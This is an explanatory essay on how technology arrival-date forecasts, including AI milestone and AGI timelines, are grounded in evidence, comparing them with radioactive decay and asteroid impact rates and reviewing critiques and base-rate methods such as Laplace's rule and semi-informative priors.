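# How forecasts of when technologies will arrive are grounded in evidence

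## Arrival-date distributions and the ones measured in nature

Technology forecasting means predicting when a machine, method or ability that does not yet exist will arrive. Governments and companies use these forecasts to decide when to invest, regulate or prepare. A single year does not show how sure the forecaster is, so many forecasters publish an arrival-date distribution, which gives the probability that the technology will have arrived by each future date. The event whose date they forecast is called the milestone.

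Physicists use the same kind of distribution for the decay of atoms, and astronomers use it for asteroid impacts. On a graph, these distributions can look much like a technology forecast, but the evidence behind them is very different. Because that evidence is so good, these cases are the easiest place to see how evidence turns into a distribution over dates.

### Reading the curve

A forecast of when a technology will arrive is usually drawn as a cumulative curve. Time runs along the horizontal axis, and the height at each date is the probability that the technology has arrived by then. The curve cannot fall, because a technology that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2035.

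A recent example comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each forecast when it would arrive (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Halstead put 60% on arrival by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's mathematical model, run with his inputs, had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

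Those figures are two points on a cumulative curve. They imply that the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, falls before January 2030, and that the 90% date falls after January 2035, if the curve reaches 90% at all. Forecasters often quote the 10% and 90% dates alongside the median because the distance between them shows how unsure the forecaster is.

The median need not be the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which announced a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, explains that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion" (self-reinforcing AI research done by AI) had slipped to 2028, while 2027 remained his most likely single year. The two differ when a distribution has a long tail of late dates, which moves the median later without moving the peak.

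The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Halstead's figures put 60% of the probability between August 2026 and January 2030, which corresponds to a steady hazard rate of about 27% a year. Half of the remaining 40% falls in the next five years, which corresponds to about 14% a year. So his curve implies that if the Automated Coder has not arrived by January 2030, the hazard rate will be roughly half what it is now.

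The gap between the right-hand end of the curve and 100% is the probability that the technology arrives later or never. Halstead's two points leave 20% for these outcomes combined and don't show how it is split between them.

A single point on the curve gives much less information than the whole curve. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) gives an example. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published the probability of large earthquakes in parts of California over the next 30 years. For the area where the Ridgecrest earthquakes struck in 2019, that probability was below 10%. To get a figure for 2019 alone, a reader has to assume how the risk is spread over the years. If it is constant, 10% over 30 years is about 0.35% a year. Lehmann recommends publishing the probability for each year so that readers don't have to make this assumption.

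### The milestone and the condition

Small changes in how a milestone is worded can change its forecast date considerably. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives forecasts for two milestones beyond the Automated Coder, either of which might be described in conversation as "AI that replaces researchers". The first is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters thought this was likely to happen during 2027. The second is an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their probabilities that it would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

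The definition can even determine whether the curve reaches 100%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model whose equations keep AI's growing share of AI research and development below 100%, so 99% automation arrives around 2032 but full automation never does. The difference matters less in practice than it seems, because the model uses Amdahl's law, by which the speed-up is 1/(1 − f) when AI does a share f of the work very fast. At 99% automation, work is already a hundred times faster. In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, the automation curve for coding levels off at a notional 105%, so there is always some level of ability at which AI does all the coding. Both limits are modelling assumptions rather than measurements, and a reader who sees only the final probability of "never" cannot tell that it depends on such an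 assumption.

The conditions a forecast assumes affect it just as much. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project did not make clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the supporting documents implied they did, while some of the forecasters assumed they did not. The group now forecasts what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

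To get an overall probability from a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown, a reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how likely the technology is to arrive on time anyway. Suppose a reader accepts Halstead's 60% by January 2030, puts the chance of a deliberate slowdown at 30%, and thinks arrival by that date is only 20% likely if one occurs. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. If a slowdown does occur, the conditional forecast can't be tested directly.

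### Iodine-131

Iodine-131 is a radioactive form of iodine that hospitals use to treat thyroid disease. Its half-life, the time in which half of a large sample decays, is about 8.02 days. A sample of N₀ atoms shrinks after t days to

N(t) = N₀ e^(−λt), where λ = ln 2 / 8.02 ≈ 0.0864 per day.

The constant λ is the hazard rate, about 8.6% a day. For a single atom the same law gives an arrival-date distribution in which the "arrival" is the decay: the probability of decay within t days is 1 − e^(−λt). For ten days that is 1 − e^(−0.864), or 58%. The 10% date comes after 1.2 days, the median after 8.0 and the 90% date after 26.6. (Over one full day the probability is 8.3%, a little under the hazard rate, since the rate applies at each moment only to an atom that is still there.)

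This hazard never changes. An atom that has lasted a month is as likely to decay in the next ten days as one that a reactor produced this morning. The curve climbs towards 100%, so the probability that an atom never decays is zero.

The 58% is a chance, a probability that belongs to a process in the world. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim. Someone who knows the half-life should have a credence of 58% that a given atom will decay within ten days, and according to accepted physics, studying that atom more closely would not improve on it. Someone who has never heard of iodine-131 will have some other credence, but the atom's chance of decay will be the same.

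The half-life comes from observing very large numbers of identical atoms. A source in which a million atoms decay each second holds about a trillion atoms of iodine-131, so the fraction that decays in a day is very close to each atom's chance of decaying that day. Unterweger, Hoppes and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured 21 sources and followed some of them for 10.9 half-lives, by which time only about one atom in 1,900 was left. They found a half-life of 8.0197 days, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0022 days. Random scatter, which more counting would reduce, accounts for only 0.0005 days of this. Most of the rest comes from the measuring procedure and would remain however many decays were counted. One source of it is a correction for decay products that build up in the radium they used as a reference.

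Other laboratories have repeated the measurement. In the reference compilation *Adopted Levels, Gammas*, Khazov, Mitropolsky and Rodionov (2006) adopt a half-life of 8.0252 ± 0.0006 days and list seven other results, ranging from 7.999 to 8.116 days. One of these, 8.040 ± 0.001, lies more than twelve standard errors from the adopted value, so at least one laboratory misjudged its accuracy. The disagreement scarcely affects the forecast, because the probability of decay within ten days varies only from 57.4% to 58.0% across the published half-lives.

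An error at NIST shows why outside checks are so important. Fitzgerald (2012), in *NIST Ionization Chamber “A” Sample-Height Corrections*, reports that a brass ring that held samples in place inside the detector had been slipping by about a millimetre a year for decades. Samples sat slightly deeper over time, so the detector's response drifted. Fitzgerald estimated corrections to 63 half-lives, 18 of which were larger than the uncertainty NIST had originally stated. The half-life of caesium-137 dropped by 104 days, eleven times its stated uncertainty. Iodine-131 decays too quickly for a slow drift to have much effect, and its half-life changed only from 8.0197 to 8.0196 days. Simulated data showed that the slippage would not have been visible in NIST's own readings, which would still have fitted a smooth decay curve. However, other national laboratories had already noticed that their half-lives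 disagreed with NIST's.

Physicists have also tested the underlying assumption that the hazard is constant. *Evidence for Correlations Between Nuclear Decay Rates and Earth-Sun Distance* (2008) proposed that decay rates vary with the seasons. If so, a half-life measured in one decade might not hold in the next. In *Evidence against solar influence on nuclear decay constants*, Pommé, Stroh and colleagues (2016) gathered more than 60 sets of measurements from 14 laboratories, some spanning four decades. The yearly variations differed between instruments, even for the same substance, which suggested that the instruments caused them. In the most stable data, any seasonal variation was at most 0.008%. The sample did not include iodine-131, but it did include eight other substances that decay in the same way.

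### Asteroid impacts

Few events come with a trillion identical copies. For large asteroid impacts, astronomers have a short record of small ones and some physics to connect the two. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* treats this as an exception among catastrophic risks: the system is purely physical, so observed small impacts can support an estimate for large ones that nobody has seen. (Its authors deny that forecasts of AI catastrophe have any such footing, which other forecasters dispute.)

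The physics enters at two points. A satellite records the energy E of a fireball, and the formula for kinetic energy turns that into a diameter, D = [12E/(πρv²)]^(1/3), once the astronomer knows the speed v and assumes a density ρ. Then a power law connects sizes. If R₀ is the yearly rate of impacts by objects wider than D₀, the rate for objects wider than D is

R(>D) = R₀ (D/D₀)^(−b).

Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, used satellite data declassified by the US government and found 14 impacts in 30 years by objects wider than about 7.5 metres, or 0.467 a year. They treat the impacts as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. The waiting time to the next impact then follows the same curve as the waiting time for an atom to decay. But the rate is based on only 14 events, so its statistical error is about 27%, roughly a thousand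 times the relative error on NIST's iodine half-life.

Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, scale the impact rates from this and other records to a common size of 10 metres. With a slope b of 2.7, which earlier fireball data support, the rate of 0.467 a year becomes about 0.21, consistent with the 0.22 ± 0.06 they report. Only two of the 14 objects were wider than 10 metres, a rate of 0.07 a year. But four more were between 9 and 10 metres, and assuming a slightly lower density would put them above 10, so the mismatch is weak evidence against the power law.

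Longer extrapolations are less reliable. Objects ten times wider are 500 times rarer if the slope is 2.7, but 63 times rarer if it is 1.8, the value Cheng and Scolnic take from records of low-frequency sound. On the Moon, where some records start from impactors a few centimetres across, the estimates for 10-metre objects differ by a factor of about a hundred, mostly because of the extrapolation.

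Astronomers also estimate the rate by using telescope surveys to estimate how many small asteroids pass near the Earth, then multiplying that number by each one's yearly probability of hitting it, about 2.6 in a billion. This gives one impact of this size every 20 to 40 years, while the fireballs imply one every two or three. The cause of the difference is still unknown. Chow and Brown found no sign that a larger body had broken up in the last 10,000 years or so and supplied the extra impactors. Cheng and Scolnic find that adding comets to their model closes much of the gap on Earth.

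The effect on the dates is large, as the waiting times show when the telescope figure is set at one impact in 30 years:

| Event | Hazard rate | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay of an iodine-131 atom | 8.6% a day | 1.2 days | 8.0 days | 26.6 days |
| Next impact, from the fireball count | 47% a year | 3 months | 1.5 years | 4.9 years |
| Next impact, from telescope surveys | 3.3% a year | 3.2 years | 21 years | 69 years |

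The direct count is more trustworthy for forecasting the next fireball because it records fireballs themselves. Chow and Brown also cite checks against other instruments that confirm the satellite energies to much better than a factor of two.

Here, unlike in the iodine case, a forecaster's credence can differ from the chance. Suppose someone knows both rates but has no idea which is right, and so puts half their credence on each. The probability of an impact within five years is 90% on the fireball rate and 15% on the telescope rate, so their overall figure is 53%, which is not the chance on either account. If five years then pass without an impact, they should move most of their credence to the lower rate, because that outcome was much more likely on it. Their probability for the next five years drops to 23%. The hazard rate in their forecast has fallen, although the real one is constant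 on both accounts.

Halstead's falling hazard for the Automated Coder can have the same source. If the milestone has not arrived by 2030, that is a reason to think it was harder than it looked. Forecasters also revise their credences about technology on much less evidence than five years of waiting. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, largely because AI had improved at coding faster than he expected.

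## What technology forecasts lack, and whether they can be justified

Technology forecasters have neither the trillions of identical trials nor the constant hazard rate that support forecasts of when an iodine atom will decay. The Automated Coder will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can count how often it arrives within five years. The same is true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody could yet judge forecasters by how well they had predicted AGI's arrival.

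The process that produces a technology also changes. Its speed depends on how much firms spend, how many skilled people work on the technology and what governments allow, and any of these can change within a year. A forecaster who has measured last year's pace exactly still has to estimate budgets and laws for the next five years.

Forecasts can cause some of this change. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became the baseline for the semiconductor industry's planning. Firms expected to fall behind if they missed it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts can also make their own predictions less likely to come true, for example by provoking new regulation. A forecast that looks wrong may then have been right about what would have happened if nobody had published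 it.

Whether a technology has arrived depends partly on how arrival is defined, whereas physicists agree on whether an atom has decayed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even for a single definition, changing how the question was framed moved answers by ten to fifteen years. AI abilities also develop unevenly, so a system may write expert-level code and still fail at simple physical reasoning. Some researchers conclude that AGI has no single threshold to forecast. Defining it as expert performance at every task provides one, but a system could transform the economy long before reaching it.

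Finally, nobody has measured the error in most of the inputs. Some models of AGI's arrival start from the computing power of the human brain, and estimates of that differ by orders of magnitude. When a slipping ring distorted NIST's half-life measurements, comparison with other laboratories' results revealed the error. But influential AI forecasting models usually come from a single team, and Sarma and colleagues found that outsiders had not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors.

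### Between atoms and inventions

These differences are matters of degree. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place forecasts on a spectrum according to how closely past cases resemble the new one. Coin tosses are at one end, followed by car insurance. No two drivers are alike, cars and roads change, and people may drive less carefully once insured. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data it uses. That is accurate enough for the insurer, which covers many drivers and soon finds out how many crash.

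Geopolitical events are harder to forecast from past cases, because circumstances are never quite the same twice and leaders read the forecasts and react to them. When forecasters were asking in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, no country had ever left it, but they could compare Greece with countries that had withdrawn from other international agreements. Such questions still have a deadline and a fairly clear answer, and forecasters answer enough of them for others to check their probabilities.

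New technologies usually lie beyond this point, some further than others. A forecast of next year's score on an existing AI test is more like an insurer's forecast than a forecast of AGI is.

### What credence should follow

Where a chance is known, it settles what a person should believe. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, called this rule the Principal Principle. Let A be an outcome, X the proposition that its chance is x, and E a person's other evidence. If C is a reasonable credence function to start from, then

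C(A | X and E) = x,

as long as E bears on the outcome only by way of its chance. Suppose someone is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Their credence in heads should be 50%, even if they know that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Those tosses are evidence about the chance, and this person has already made up their mind about that, perhaps unreasonably. A reliable witness who saw the toss is a different matter, because the witness's report bears directly on the outcome. (Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant, as *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* notes.)

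It follows that a person who is unsure of the chance should average over the possibilities, as in the 53% for an asteroid impact within five years. A technology forecaster can do the same with rival hazard rates, but the principle does not supply the weights. Lewis assumes that people start from reasonable credences and declines to say what makes them reasonable. One old proposal is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives when a person has no reason to favour any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces it to the classical theory of probability. The principle of indifference works well for dice but badly for dates, because the answer can depend on how the forecaster describes the problem. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the remaining work on a machine will take between two and ten years at a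 steady speed. If every duration in that range is equally likely, the probability that the machine arrives within four years is 25%. But the forecaster could equally well say that the speed is between a tenth and a half of the work per year. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the probability is 62.5%.

So the weights need some support from evidence, such as past cases, trends, models or the judgement of people who know the field.

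Chances can also change with time. Lewis imagines someone walking through a labyrinth and tossing a coin at each fork. At 11:00 the chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42%. By 11:30, after some bad turns, it might be 26%, and by 11:45, after better ones, it might be 78%. If a technology has a chance of arriving by 2030, that chance will also change as projects succeed or fail. A forecaster who revises their estimate may therefore be responding to a change in the chance itself rather than correcting a mistake.

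### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can use evidence to persuade a sceptic in only three ways. They argue that all three fail when the forecast is the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

Induction means arguing from past cases, as insurers do. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

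Deduction means working out a probability from a trusted model. In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes puts the probability of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts and only its location is uncertain. Asteroid forecasters can similarly rely on physics. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people will govern it, and no theory of these is nearly as reliable.

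The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median for superforecasters, people chosen for their skill at forecasting, was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judgement must still rest on induction or deduction, and that relying on it only spares the forecaster from explaining the reasoning.

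A good track record might make up for the missing explanation, but they argue that it cannot show whether someone overestimates very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except that they never go below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They then ask how many questions it would take for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

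The number of questions needed to tell the two forecasters apart depends on the average gap in their scores. Only one question in a hundred separates them, and the difference there is slight. If ε is the 1% floor, the average gap is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses the squared error. Luck adds a variance of about 0.1 per question, so the number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. It is about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier rule.

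These figures depend heavily on how the test is set up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions are about events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. So a test made up of rare events could expose someone who exaggerates their probability. It would not establish whether someone judges the risk of extinction from AI well, because a person who judges the risk of floods or bank failures well may still judge extinction badly.

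Narayanan and Kapoor object to using numerical forecasts of such risks to justify burdensome policies. They accept forecasting these risks as an academic activity, and they largely accept that unique events can have probabilities. But they hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This test is much stricter than the one a company applies when planning its own investments.

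### How much applies to arrival dates

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the argument is weaker against forecasts of when a technology will arrive. They think forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile, and that success with earlier milestones is evidence of skill with later ones. Forecasters can learn from past technologies, and researchers can measure improvement in many AI abilities.

The difficulty with rare events also matters less, because most of an arrival-date distribution lies between the extremes. If events have a true probability of 50%, and one forecaster says 50% while another says 60%, about 270 questions are enough to give the first a 95% chance of the better Brier score. That is still a lot of questions, and the calculation assumes that outcomes are independent, whereas AI milestones tend to come early or late together. A record of 30 milestones may therefore show little more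 than that a forecaster was too cautious about one general trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 settled questions out of the 172 in the 2022 tournament. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% probability to this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress, but it took three years to find that out. Accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view on extinction.

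But the easiest milestones to check may not be the ones that matter. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought policymakers could learn very little from it, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

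### Why forecasters give numbers anyway

Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, argues that giving a probability is a clearer way to express a judgement people already make in words. If engineers think a Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely", a space agency will want to know whether they mean 5% or 25%, because its plans might depend on the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of verbal judgement when they write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk. Putting a number on "likely" would make it easier to see how far they disagree with others.

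Changes in a forecast probability can also be informative when its exact level is hard to defend. On Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. Someone following only the news would have struggled to judge from conflicting reports how fast the danger was growing. This single successful case doesn't show how often such changes are informative.

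Critics sometimes object that a precise figure suggests more knowledge than the forecaster has. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads. After ten heads in a row, someone certain that the first coin is fair will stay at 50%, while someone who initially thought every bias of the second coin equally likely will move to 92%. The first credence is more resilient, which means that it moves less in response to new evidence.

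Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, recommend reporting a probability and, separately, its resilience, meaning how far new information might shift it. In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him estimates between about 30% and 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Obama found the spread confusing and settled on fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given him a single probability and an indication of its resilience. Knowing the resilience would have helped him decide whether to act or wait.

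They also argue that people cannot avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose someone must choose between two bets for the same prize, one that a foreign leader will lose office this year and one that a marble drawn from an urn will be red. If 30 of the urn's 100 marbles are red and the person bets on the urn, they must think the leader is at most 30% likely to lose office. An experimenter could find the person's probability by varying the number of red marbles until the person had no preference between the bets.

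Similarly, suppose a government can spend $10 million now to avoid losing $50 million if a technology arrives by 2030. Spending pays off on average if the probability of arrival is above 20%. If the government cares only about the average cost and decides not to spend, it is acting as if the probability were 20% or less.

But this does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor. The government's choice shows whether its estimate is above or below 20%, but gives no reason to think the estimate is right.

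### Probabilities without measurements

In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Vaden Masrani rejects such estimates altogether. He argues that probability is useful for learning about the world only when it is based on a dataset. If a belief replaces the dataset, the mathematics looks the same, but the result is a claim to knowledge that nobody has.

Masrani supports this with an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could anticipate a discovery would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. Masrani extends this to probabilities, saying that people cannot assign them to events they do not know about. He exempts conditional predictions, which state what will happen if something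 else does.

If he is right, most technology forecasts are worthless, since inventions are new knowledge. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, but its dates would still be worthless because researchers would still have discoveries to make. But people can forecast when a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. Anyone can describe today what it would mean for an AI company to prefer losing its programmers to losing its AI by January 2030, whether or not that happens. Chip makers planned around Moore's law before engineers had worked out all the methods they would need to keep up with it.

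Masrani's demand for data is harder to answer. When his opponent suggests that credences might be correlated with objective probabilities, he replies that there are no objective probabilities for the unconditional future. Milestones that have already been settled offer a partial answer. They show only how well forecasters have done in the past, and that record helps less the more a new question differs from the old ones.

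Masrani also argues that people cannot make decisions by calculating expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Before someone can calculate whether to drink tea or coffee, they have to choose which options and consequences to consider and assign the probabilities and values. If those choices needed calculations too, the process would never begin. This shows that making a decision takes more than the calculation, which can still be useful once someone has chosen the inputs. Masrani accepts the calculation when the inputs are measurements, and in *The Credence Assumption* he says that his arguments do not apply to the use of probability as a tool.

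His alternative, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, is to propose options, criticise them, and choose the one that best survives the criticism. This can expose bad plans, but when timing matters, the criticism will often involve a probability. For example, one objection to a ten-year construction project might be that a new technology will probably make it obsolete before it opens.

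### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers accept that credences can guide decisions but deny that each one has to be a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the alternative to a committee whose members each have a precise set of probabilities and together represent one person's beliefs. Every member gives a 50% chance of heads for a coin known to be fair, but their answers might range from 0 to 100% for a coin of unknown bias. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who wrote that declining to give a definite number can be a "very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not support one.

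Friedman and Zeckhauser think a range of probabilities makes no difference to a decision, because someone with no reason to favour any part of it should act on the midpoint. For arrival dates, this has the same problem as the principle of indifference, because the midpoint depends on how the range is expressed. Suppose the probability that a technology arrives within ten years is somewhere between 10% and 90%. The midpoint is 50%. But if the forecaster converts both ends into constant hazard rates and takes the midpoint of those, the probability is 70%.

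A forecaster who gives a range of probabilities instead of a single number can never learn from evidence if the range runs from 0 to 100%. Suppose they observe something ten times more probable if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A credence of 50% would rise to 91%, but the ends of the range would not move, so it would still run from 0 to 100%. A narrower range avoids this problem. For example, a range of 10% to 90% would become 53% to 99%. But the forecaster then has to justify the ends of the range, which may be no easier than justifying a single number.

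Using a range of probabilities can also lead to bad decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, so taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But someone whose probability for heads ranges from 0 to 100% cannot say whether either bet is better than refusing it, and under some decision rules they may refuse both. Philosophers have proposed rules that forbid refusing both, but at least one of these rules gives odd results in other cases.

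A range is most useful when the decision would be the same anywhere within it. In the $10 million example, spending the money makes sense at every probability from 30% to 60%, so the government doesn't need to settle on one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend AI policies that, in the same way, make sense across many estimates of the risk. If the range is 10% to 60%, the decision changes within it, at 20%, and the government needs either better evidence or some other reason to choose.

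## Base rates from past technologies and research problems

A base rate is how often something happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class, that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. Insurers have large reference classes, but forecasters of a new technology have less evidence. They can look at how long earlier technologies took to develop and how long people have already tried and failed to develop the new one.

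### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose people have tried to build a machine for n years without success. The observed success rate is zero, but using that rate as the forecast would rule out every invention that has not been made yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced the same problem in reverse when he asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The observed rate is 100%, but certainty seems too strong, especially after only two or three sunrises.

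His solution treats each year (or day) as a trial with the same unknown probability p of success. Before the first trial, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures each value of p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of success in the next trial is the average of p under those weights:

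∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession for a run of failures. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the share of attempts that succeeded.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 the field had failed for 64 years. The rule gives a probability of 1/66 for 2021, 1/67 for 2022 if 2021 fails too, and so on. The probability of 16 more failures is

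65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because all the other terms cancel. That leaves a 20% probability of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high. By the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with a probability of 50%, and within ten years with a probability of 91%. The early figures also depend on the length of a trial: with monthly trials, the ten-year figure is 99%. (After 64 years the length hardly matters, and monthly trials still give 20% by 2036.)

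Laplace's rule also implies that anything that has gone on for a long time has about an even chance of lasting as long again. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Someone applying the rule would expect it to last about another month, although everyone knows that buildings usually stand for decades.

### Adding a starting guess

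Davidson's remedy is to replace Laplace's 50% with a lower first-trial probability, 1/N, which reflects how hard the task looked before anyone tried it. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, a prior being a credence that someone holds before taking further evidence into account. The initial weights are now proportional to (1 − p)^(N−2), which favours small values of p. After n failures the probability of success in the next year is 1/(N + n), and the probability of failing in all of the next m years is

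(N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives back Laplace's rule. With Davidson's preferred first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 failed years and 16 to come, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%. The same formula gives a whole arrival-date distribution for each starting guess:

| First-trial probability | In 2021 | By 2036 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% | 55% | 2085 |
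| 1/100 | 0.61% | 8.9% | 33% | 2183 |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 4.2% | 18% | 2383 |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 1.5% | 7% | 3083 |

The starting guess decides most of the result. Lowering it from 1/100 to 1/1000 cuts the probability of success by 2036 by a factor of six. The 64 years of failure matter much less, and someone who expected the work to take a thousand years learns little from them. Without those years, the probability of success in a 16-year period would have been 5.1% with a starting guess of 1/300 and 1.6% with 1/1000.

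In Davidson's framework, researchers' long failure to build AGI rules out very high probabilities of AGI by 2036, but it cannot bring the probability much below 5%. The failure alone is therefore not enough to show that AGI must be far off, as is commonly argued. A lower estimate requires either other evidence or an argument that AGI looked extremely hard from the beginning.

The forecaster must also choose how quickly failures should lower the estimate. Davidson's full formula for the probability in the next year is 1/(N + n/v), where a larger v makes the starting guess more resistant to failures. If the starting guess is 1/100 (N = 100), then 50 failures (n = 50) reduce it to 1/150 when v is 1, to 1/600 when v is 0.1, and only to 1/105 when v is 10. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers his 4.2% estimate to 3.6%.

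A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report on the forum LessWrong, called the method useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" that could have a sensible probability. That is a fair description of research, but the first-trial probability is easier to judge by how long it implies the work will take. When v is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% probability of success within a century and a 50% probability within 299 years.

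The formula also makes 1957, when the field had barely started, the most likely single year for AGI. Davidson therefore tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, without assuming how many remained in 2020. He kept the probability of success within a century at 25%. Requiring two achievements raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. The number of achievements required affects the forecast, but less than the starting guess does.

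### How long ambitious technologies took

Davidson took his starting guess mainly from ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. His supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists past advances with rough dates. Physicists went from not knowing about the strong nuclear force in 1930 to building a nuclear power plant in 1951. Steam engines took from 1712 to 1860 to supply 80% of the power used in the United States. The 11 durations he used have a mean of 78 years and a median of 75, which would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

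The durations have different endpoints. The nuclear case ends with the first working plant, while the solar case runs from the first panel in 1881 to 2017, when solar supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity. Ending each case at the first working device would shorten the average considerably.

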